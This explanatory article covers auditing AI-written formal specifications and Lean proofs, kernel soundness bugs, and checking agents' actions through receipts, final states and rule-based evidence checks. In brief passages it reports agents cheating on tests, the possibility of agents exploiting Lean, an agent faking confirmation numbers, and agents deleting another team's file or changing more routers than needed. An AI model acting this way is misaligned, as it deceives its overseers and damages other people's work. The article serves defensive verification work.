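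A further set of checks tested the specifications more directly, and included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed these checks. Many correct programs therefore had an inadequate specification. This does no harm when the program is delivered, but a faulty later version could satisfy the same specification.

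### What agents' specifications leave out

Completely vacuous specifications seem to be rare when agents have to write a real one. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 Rust programs that Verus had accepted and whose specifications were written by models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Only 104 had a precondition that no input could meet or a postcondition that every output would satisfy. But 23.6% failed at least one concrete test of the specification, and only 42.3% passed every check, including a comparison with a reference specification.

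A typical fault is a missing clause. One function had to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, the result [9] would satisfy the specification. Deleting `best in xs` from the full specification of `Largest` would leave the same gap.

The 42.3% figure is probably too harsh. More than half of the flagged programs failed only because Verus could not prove that their specification matched the reference, which doesn't show that the two differ. Reviewers also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 references that looked suspicious. One reference for finding the smallest element of an array didn't require the result to be in the array, although specifications from five different models did.

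Omissions also occur in work on real software. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asks agents to resolve reported problems with machine-checked proofs. In 81 of 500 attempts, all three judges rejected the specification as unfaithful but accepted everything else. In one of these attempts, the program had to return a particular text when a value overflowed. The specification recorded only that the program had returned some fallback text, so a program that returned the wrong text would still satisfy it.

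Stanford's *VeriBench* measures omissions by comparing agents' Lean files with human-checked theorems. The files from Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 always compiled, but by an AI judge's estimate, their theorems covered only about 10% of the reference theorems. One task concerns a function that copies bytes into a buffer. Its key theorem is that a copy succeeds only if the source fits. A specification that merely restates what the function returns would also hold for an unsafe version.

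Agents can also copy a program's faults into its specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement and a faulty C program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. Across the three models, the faulty program passed verification in 185 cases, 111 because the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour and 74 because it was too weak. The models answered without extended reasoning, so stronger set-ups may do better.

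The same researchers found that judging specifications by how often they lead to a proof can favor those that copy the code. On correct programs, 22.7% of specifications written from the code alone led to a complete proof, compared with 18.5% of those written from the code and the requirement. In one task, the requirement defined the size of a figure step by step, and the program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. The solver immediately verified the program against a specification that repeated the formula. A specification that followed the requirement was arguably more faithful, but the solver could not prove that it agreed with the formula. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar effect for tests. The same remedy applies here, which is for someone to write the specification before they see the code.

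### Assumptions that nothing can meet

An impossible assumption has the same effect as `assume(false)`: the specification becomes easy to prove, whatever it promises. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, show how a translator can introduce such an assumption by accident. They gave several systems this faulty step from a mathematical solution: 3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x. A system called Kimina translated the step into Lean as:

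∀x ∈ ℕ: 3^x = 5 ⟹ 3^(x+2) = 51

Kimina had made x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, and none of them is 5, so the assumption cannot hold and the false claim becomes provable. When the step contained the correct 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

The benchmark finds such cases without reference translations. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps and used a model to put an error into each. A system translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. The system has silently corrected the error if its translation of a faulty step is true, and has introduced an error if its translation of a correct step is false. When the prover can prove neither the translation nor its negation, the benchmark does not count the case, so the results are lower bounds.

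All four systems built for translating mathematics into Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the most accurate of them on correct steps, did this most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less. Training a system to produce provable statements probably encourages this behavior. *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' proof steps, was also less reliable on incorrect steps, which most need checking. Experts judged that it handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

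A statement that has been repaired until it compiles may still not say what was meant. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of the translations, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as both compiling and faithful to the original. Human reviewers checked the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful.

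One of those errors shows how hard they can be to see. The textbook correctly says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity, so the Lean version is false.

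Access to Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of the agent's translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76. When the agent could use these messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the statements it finished in one or two steps, but 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Hard statements take longer anyway, but a specification that an agent has rewritten many times deserves an especially careful look.

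Newer models do far better on this task. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements into versions that compiled. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, and a closer review by two AI models found a real translation error in only 4 of the 54. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook theorems are also more precise than most requests for software, so these results don't show that newer models would translate a client's request equally well.

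### Models of running systems

When a proof is about a separate model of a program, the model can be wrong even if the property is right. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on modeling eleven pieces of real software in TLA+, ranging from a simple lock to the election procedure of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The benchmark checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the code, and keeps properties that the real system should have.

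To test conformance, the researchers record what the real software does. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* describes a later version of the method, which cuts each recording into short windows containing the state before an action, the action and the state after it. A model checker then tests whether the TLA+ model allows that step. This gives a pass rate for each action, so people can see which part of the model is wrong.

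In the rerun that SIGOPS reports, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the expected properties. The team had become suspicious when Claude modelled etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol. The result passed the syntax check and ran without trouble, but was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

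Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper wrongly included some states and left out others. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model kept both, so it could enter states that ZooKeeper never reaches, which can cause false alarms. The model also ignored any message from a newer election round, whereas a real server advances its round counter and then handles the message. As a result, the model lacked states that ZooKeeper passes through in every election. A model checker would never examine those states, so the check could pass even if they contained a fault.

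These scores came from models that mostly wrote a TLA+ description from what they had read. Coding agents that explore the code themselves do better, and the team reports that its own agent, Specula, gets full scores for conformance and expected properties on the current tasks.

### An audit in six steps

Someone other than the builder can look for all these faults before anyone spends effort on a proof:

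1. Read the specification and every definition it uses.
2. Run it on right and wrong inputs and outputs.
3. Search for a wrong result that it accepts.
4. Show that its assumptions can be met.
5. Prove some consequences that ought to follow from it.
6. If the proof concerns a separate model, run the model and the program on the same inputs.

The first check is to read the specification, which takes little effort and catches plain mistakes. The reader should put each clause into everyday words and compare the result with the original request, without looking at the program. Definitions matter as much as the main statement. For example, only the definition of `MaxCorrect` shows that, despite its name, the specification requires only a non-negative number.

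Readers tend to miss omissions from a specification and conventions hidden in a library. The matrix example suggests that verdicts from three mathematicians would not guarantee faithfulness, since its three human reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. AI readers have the same weakness. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications that it had written itself. The model approved 49 of the 191 that failed a concrete test.

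### Running the specification

A specification is a condition, so a person or a tool can evaluate it on particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues compile Verus specifications into ordinary Rust functions to do this. They use four kinds of case, which they illustrate with a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Case | The specification should | A faulty specification that gets it wrong |
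|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept it | Requires each element to exceed the one before, so it rejects repeated numbers |
| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted | Reject it | Checks only the length of the list |
| Right output: −1 when 24 is absent from the first list | Accept it | Allows only positions in the list |
| Wrong output: position 3 for the number 20 | Reject it | Accepts any position that holds 20 |

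Testing a specification requires invalid inputs and wrong outputs as well as valid inputs and right outputs. With only valid inputs and right outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed on 76.6% of the benchmark's 581 tasks, but with all four kinds it passed on 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, reached 77.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a program for a task it had failed to specify correctly. Of 187 tasks where it had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 when asked for a Python program instead.

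Good invalid test cases for a specification each break only one rule. In the *VerusEval* experiments, Wang and colleagues deleted the condition N > 0 from one specification, and the tests didn't detect the change. Every invalid input in the set also broke another condition, so the specification still rejected them all.

This step misses anything that the chosen cases don't cover. It can also miss a specification that is too strong, however many cases there are, if the expected outputs all come from running the program. Suppose a program must return the position of the largest element, and any of the tied positions is acceptable if there is a tie. If the program returns the first and the specification requires the first, the program's outputs will never reveal the fault. Wang and colleagues made postconditions stricter in 72 specifications, in ways the program could still satisfy, and their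 tests caught none of them. The cases should therefore include acceptable outputs that the program would not produce.

### Counterexamples, assumptions and consequences

A search for counterexamples goes beyond cases that people choose. A fresh agent or a solver can look for a result that satisfies the specification but breaks the requirement, or plant faults in the program and see whether it still verifies. When the requirement allows only one answer for each input, there is a more systematic check. Write S(xs, r) for "result r satisfies the specification for list xs", and try to prove:

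∀xs, a, b: S(xs, a) ∧ S(xs, b) ⟹ a = b

The proof for the full specification of `Largest` is short. Both a and b are in the list, and neither is smaller than any element, so a ≤ b and b ≤ a. For `MaxCorrect`, the claim fails with a = 0 and b = 1. The check doesn't show that the single answer is the right one, since a specification of the smallest element would also pass. A search that finds no counterexample proves the claim only if it covered every possibility.

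One input that satisfies all the assumptions is enough to show that they can be met. The list [5, 3, 7] does this for `Largest`, but no suitable x exists for Kimina's version of 3^x = 5. Asking a tool to derive a contradiction is a weaker check, because the tool may fail to find one that exists. A single example does not show that the assumptions allow every input they should. A precondition that all elements are positive allows [5, 3, 7] but excludes a week of sub-zero temperatures, so the auditor should try an example of each kind of input that people will use.

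Another way to check a specification is to prove facts that must follow from it if it is right. For example, the largest element of two lists joined together should be the larger of their two maxima. A person can write down a few such facts before reading the specification, then ask an agent to prove them from it. It is impossible to prove from `MaxCorrect` even that the result is at least as large as the first element, which reveals the missing clause.

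Proving that a specification has the consequences it should have is a useful check only if people think of the right consequences. As with metamorphic tests, weak ones provide little evidence that the specification is right. A failed proof may also mean only that the prover missed a proof that exists.

A second specification, written separately from the same request, can reveal consequences that one person would overlook. If each specification implies the other, they mean the same thing. If not, the clause that fails shows where to look, as it did for the reference that omitted the requirement that the smallest element be in the array. Two agents can still misread the request in the same way, and proofs of equivalence are often hard to find. In the study of textbook translations, Zhang and colleagues used automatic tools to compare 183 pairs of Lean statements that their judges had accepted.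 The tools proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

### Comparing the model with the program

If the model can run, Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential testing, which means running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. A mismatch is more useful to find when a tool, rather than an AI, wrote the translation, because correcting one of the tool's rules also corrects its translations of other programs. For a system with many servers, the model can be checked against recorded steps instead of generated inputs, as in SysMoBench.

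Recordings cover only the code that ran. In one test of a lock that several threads can share, no recording used one of the lock's operations, so the test did not check the model's version of that operation. The comparison also simplifies some states, for instance by replacing a log with its length and last entry, which can hide differences in earlier entries.

A model that allowed every possible step would match every recording, so comparing the model with recordings has to be combined with proving that it has the properties the real system should have. If the program has a fault, a model that copies the fault will match the program on every input.

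## Accepting a finished proof

The words "checked in Lean" on a repository can mean much less than they seem to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to judge them in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's main example is a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026, a little under half of them with Lean code. The post recommends asking four questions, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

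1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

How suspicious to be depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a precaution, and Buzzard has no reason to think OpenAI's files would fail the checks. In many cases, people haven't done the checks yet.

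### Reading the statement

A person has to read the main theorem's statement, because Lean cannot tell whether it is the intended one. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that doesn't express the intended theorem is more dangerous, since it can have a valid proof.

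The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that result impressive in itself, but checking the Lean code cannot confirm the conjecture.

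A short statement can take a long time to read if it uses many definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the list's regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

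Buzzard considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it. But this argument doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and only a careful reader would notice.

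Fermat's Last Theorem has a much longer proof, but accepting it takes far less human reading than the 5,600 lines of definitions in the classification. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and that an automatic comparison matched the final statement to the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Nobody has to read the definitions that occur only inside the proof, because the kernel checks that the final statement follows even if one of them does not mean what its name suggests.

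Lean also doesn't check the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This does not weaken the theorem, because the Lean proof is a proof in its own right, but anyone who wants to reuse or teach the written argument still needs a human referee to check it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though people can still check a particular translation.

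### Building the code

Building the project makes Lean process every file and pass the proofs to the kernel. This catches missing files, unfinished steps and proofs that don't work. The build should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs during the build, including ones that delete files.

An ordinary computer may not be able to compile a large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, Buzzard's machine quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it did compile. De Moura mentions another Lean project of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of rechecking proofs with other kernels does not scale to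 that size. Many readers will therefore have to rely on someone else's build. They should at least find out who ran it, on which version of the files, and with which release of Lean.

The release matters because Lean changes often. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files of a website written by AI agents. Two files that nobody had changed no longer compiled under the newest release. The agents repaired both without altering any statement. A failed build is a reason to withhold acceptance and ask for the right release, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false.

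### Axioms and a trusted copy of the statement

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is missing. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every unproved assumption the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so it reveals when a proof is missing.

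A normal list contains at most three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone groups related objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any non-empty type.

If `sorryAx` appears in the list, a proof somewhere is incomplete. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption. Some proofs also rely on a calculation by compiled code that the kernel does not repeat. In older releases of Lean, `Lean.trustCompiler` appears in the list for these proofs.

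These checks assume that the submitted code is honest. Lean lets code change how the system interprets what follows, so a dishonest file could alter what the displayed statement means. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms.
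2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it in a simple format.
3. Outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, the kernel checks the exported proof.
4. The tool confirms that the proved statement matches the reader's and uses only the permitted axioms.

Comparator can't detect a mistake in the reader's own file. It also relies on the sandbox, the kernel and its own code.

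| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Read the statement and its definitions | A different, weaker or wrong theorem |
| Build the project | Missing files and proofs that don't work |
| Print the axioms | Missing proofs in dependencies, and extra assumptions |
| Run the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that entered the project without a proper check |
| Run comparator | Submitted code that changes the statement's meaning or interferes with the check |
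| Check the exported proof with a second kernel | Most bugs in the official kernel |

### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

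De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel had omitted a check when handling certain data type definitions. Someone could exploit this to make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any theorem. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's files to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

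The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Only code that sent a definition directly to the kernel could exploit it, because the part of Lean that normally processes definitions would have rejected the faulty one. A proof was therefore very unlikely to use the bug by accident. But Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator was not enough to stop a deliberate exploit. Comparator did protect against another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found earlier that month with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator keeps the two in separate processes.

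After the fix, the developers looked for similar mistakes in the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity that found several more. They fixed all of these, added tests and made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. De Moura's postmortem does not mention rechecking existing proofs, but a newer kernel has since checked all of Mathlib.

Lean had a good record before 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel in the entire release history of Lean 3, the previous major version. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the sudden run of discoveries to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean unless someone asked it to. But agents do cheat on ordinary tests, so it seems sensible to prepare for unprompted attempts to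 exploit Lean too.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could come from a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel helps if its bugs differ from those of the first. Nanoda did not have the official Lean kernel's July bug, but it accepted the false Collatz disproof because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the Lean one, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

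Bugs fixed in August, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes, gave nanoda a more mixed record:

| Fault that could let the official kernel accept a false proof | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| The omitted check from July | Did not share it, but an older version accepted the false proof because of another bug |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected the false proofs |
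| A faulty test of whether an expression is a logical statement | Accepted the false proof too |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Unaffected, because it doesn't use that runtime |

The faulty test shows that separately written kernels can share a mistake. Copying code makes this more likely. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the July bug because its developer had carried over that part of the official kernel.

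In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second kernels are worth the trouble. As of July 30, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and preferred to keep the kernel small and derive complicated features from a few basic rules. Nanoda has since rejected false proofs that Lean's official kernel accepted, so the objection no longer holds in general. But people looking for bugs had built those proofs on purpose, and both kernels accepted the one false proof that someone had presented as a famous result. The case for a simpler kernel remains strong, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs.

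They have also built kernels and proved them correct. Claude wrote one, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two use different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both kernels. Lean now includes four extra kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. If they disagree, the reader should not accept the proof until someone has explained why.

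Checking a proof with more kernels can't correct a wrong statement. Six kernels accepted all 26 files behind the Artificial Wasteland website, yet 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. Extra kernels also can't catch a false axiom that the reader has permitted, an error in the logic they all implement, or a fault in the exported file they all read.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

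A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. In *Trust*, ammkrn distinguishes trusting a proof from trusting a program that someone has compiled and run. A proof about a Lean program concerns its source code, but users run machine code, so trusting the program requires trusting more layers than trusting the proof does.

| Layer | What has to be right | What can reveal a fault |
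|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts only proofs that follow the rules of the logic | A second kernel |
| Axioms | They do not contradict each other or the logic | The printed list, and mathematical study of the logic |
| Definitions | They mean what the reader takes them to mean | Reading them and trying examples |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | Tests of the compiled program |
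| Runtime | Memory, text and large numbers behave as the proof assumes | Fuzzing, or a kernel that does not use this runtime |
| Operating system | It loads the right files and provides memory correctly | A run on a different system |
| Hardware | It carries out each instruction correctly | A run on a different machine |

Mathematicians have studied the logic itself for decades. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version of the logic would therefore produce a contradiction in that set theory, which mathematicians have examined closely.

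At the compiler layer, Lean turns a program into C, and another compiler turns the C into machine code. Libraries can also replace a slow Lean function with a faster version written in another language. The proof is about the slow function, so users have to trust that the faster version agrees with it unless someone has proved that separately.

A kernel is also a compiled program, so the lower layers can affect even a proof that nobody intends to run. The memory corruption fixed in August is one example. The same release of Lean required a newer version of the library it uses for very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. A proof about machine code avoids the compiler but needs a formal model of the processor, as the OSS-Fuzz proofs did.

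### Bugs outside the proved part

Bugs found in verified software are often in code that the proofs don't cover. Kirancodes.me describes a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Testing with random programs found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in the verified parts that optimise code.

The two bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip fit this pattern, since one was in the unproved archive reader and the other in Lean's runtime. The archive reader relied on the file size stated in the archive, whereas `unzip` compares that size with the actual file before allocating memory. The runtime bug affected every Lean program that used the faulty function, whether or not the program had proofs.

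A bug outside the kernel can make a false proof look finished. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The security company found the cause, a fault in a low-level text-handling function, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault affected stable releases up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Check marks in a screenshot or on the proof author's computer are therefore no substitute for rechecking the files with a current release.

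For software, the reader should also compare the theorems with the list of files and note which functions no theorem mentions. These are often the parts that read input, write output or call other programs. The RISC-V interpreter Fang and Xiong described had only 88 such lines, so a person could read them all. Larger unproved parts need ordinary tests and review, and programs that open files from strangers also need fuzzing.

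## Checking reports, research and actions that have no formal specification

Much of the work that people delegate has no formal specification to prove it against. To write one for "make this document accurate", someone would first have to list every claim in the document and identify the facts that determine whether each is true. Most of those facts lie outside the document, and some claims, such as "customers distrust the product", are too vague to be clearly true or false. Accuracy alone is also not enough, because an empty document contains no errors. A useful report has to include what matters to its reader.

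"Choose an informative experiment" is just as hard to specify. A statistician can calculate how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty, but someone must first supply a list of possible explanations, a probability for each, and a prediction of the results each would produce. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the calculation will not reveal it.

### Parts that a program can check

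Even so, these tasks usually contain parts that a program can check.

| Part of the work | Mechanical check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Open the cited document and find the quoted words | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Figure | Recalculate it from the stored data | Whether the data are right, and whether this is the figure that matters |
| File or database record | Read it after the action and compare it with the expected state | Changes anywhere the check did not look |
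| Receipt | Ask the service that issued it whether the number, date and amount match | Whether the action should have happened |
| Permission | Compare the log of the agent's actions with the list of approved ones | Whether an approved action was wise |

A receipt has to come from the service itself, because an agent can write a convincing confirmation number into its report. Permissions and final states need separate checks because, as Zhu and Cai point out, an agent can make the expected tool call without authorisation and without achieving the desired result. Both checks are easier when the agent uses an interface where each request names an operation and its inputs. The service can then identify the caller, reject malformed requests and keep a record, which is much harder when the agent clicks through a website.

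### What an action left behind

Suppose an agent has to refund £30 for order 1042. The payment service's reply that it accepted the request does not show that the refund went through. Checking the final state means reading the records afterwards to confirm that order 1042 has exactly one refund, that it is for £30, and that no other order has changed. The other orders matter because an agent can reach its goal by damaging something else. In Gray Swan's test, for example, an agent freed up shared storage by deleting another team's file.

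Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built such a check for computer networks. Each agent in their system controls one router and cannot see the others, so no agent can tell whether the whole network works. The check has three parts:

1. Before the work starts, a fixed list sets out the observations that must hold at the end. Each entry names a router, an exact command, and the result that counts as success.
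2. After the agents finish, a trusted program runs the commands and stores the replies with their sources. The agents cannot create or alter these records.
3. A counter goes up after every configuration command. Any observation with an older counter value is out of date, and the program has to collect it again.

The researchers replayed 45 recorded sequences of agents' commands on fresh networks. The commands produced the intended network in 32 cases and failed in 13. A method that used only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the sequences, so it blocked all 32 successful ones. With the observations collected afterwards, the system's verdicts matched a separate evaluator's in all 45 cases.

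In another test, the researchers started with observations that looked satisfactory, then attributed them to the wrong source, swapped in a different record, or broke the network after collecting them. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27 sets of evidence, including nine for networks that no longer worked. The checks on source and freshness rejected all 27.

An agent can reach a correct final state and still make an overly broad change. When the researchers planted a fault in one router, agents repaired the network in all nine runs that allowed a repair, but every time they sent commands to all three routers. A limit on which routers may change would have flagged this. The method also depends on accurate reports from the routers, and it cannot detect failures in properties that are not on the list.

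### Models that accepted every altered dossier

Zhang and colleagues call the evidence for one decision a dossier. To find out whether a language model could spot problems that their fixed checks missed, they took six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one visible defect:

- an outdated snapshot of the network
- output attributed to a command that was not on the list
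- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a summary from a monitoring system, presented as a router's own output.

Two model verifiers, running GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each dossier three times without being told which ones had defects. The researchers also ran the same dossiers through a rule-based checker they had written for these four defects.

| Verifier | Clean dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers rejected |
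|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

This is a good reason to use fixed rules for known defects. Once someone can describe a defect exactly, a rule that checks for it takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and is not affected by how plausible the text looks. Asking the models again would not have helped, since all six verdicts on each altered dossier were wrong.

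The result does not show that rules are enough. The researchers knew the four defects when they wrote the checker, so its perfect score is no evidence that it would catch others, such as a reply that breaks off halfway. The study also used only six clean dossiers and two fairly small models, and a stronger model might have noticed more. In the researchers' system, a model can block acceptance but cannot overrule a failed rule. This seems sensible, particularly if people add a rule for each new kind of defect they find.

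### Judging research proposals

Nobody can write a rule for whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so the only available check may be expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict that opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

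The experts' first opinions were a poor standard. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

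The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. A high score on those tests is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge proposals.

With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. The standard error for a model that guesses is

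√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so guessing would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. A model slightly below 50% may just be guessing.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. Anyone who uses a model to compare proposals should at least run both orders and distrust a preference that changes with the order.

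A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection has some force, because the researchers had 90 minutes before the discussions to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. The labels also record which proposals experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

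Models do much better when results decide the score. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that agents' best methods for reducing ten measurable faults in AI models beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

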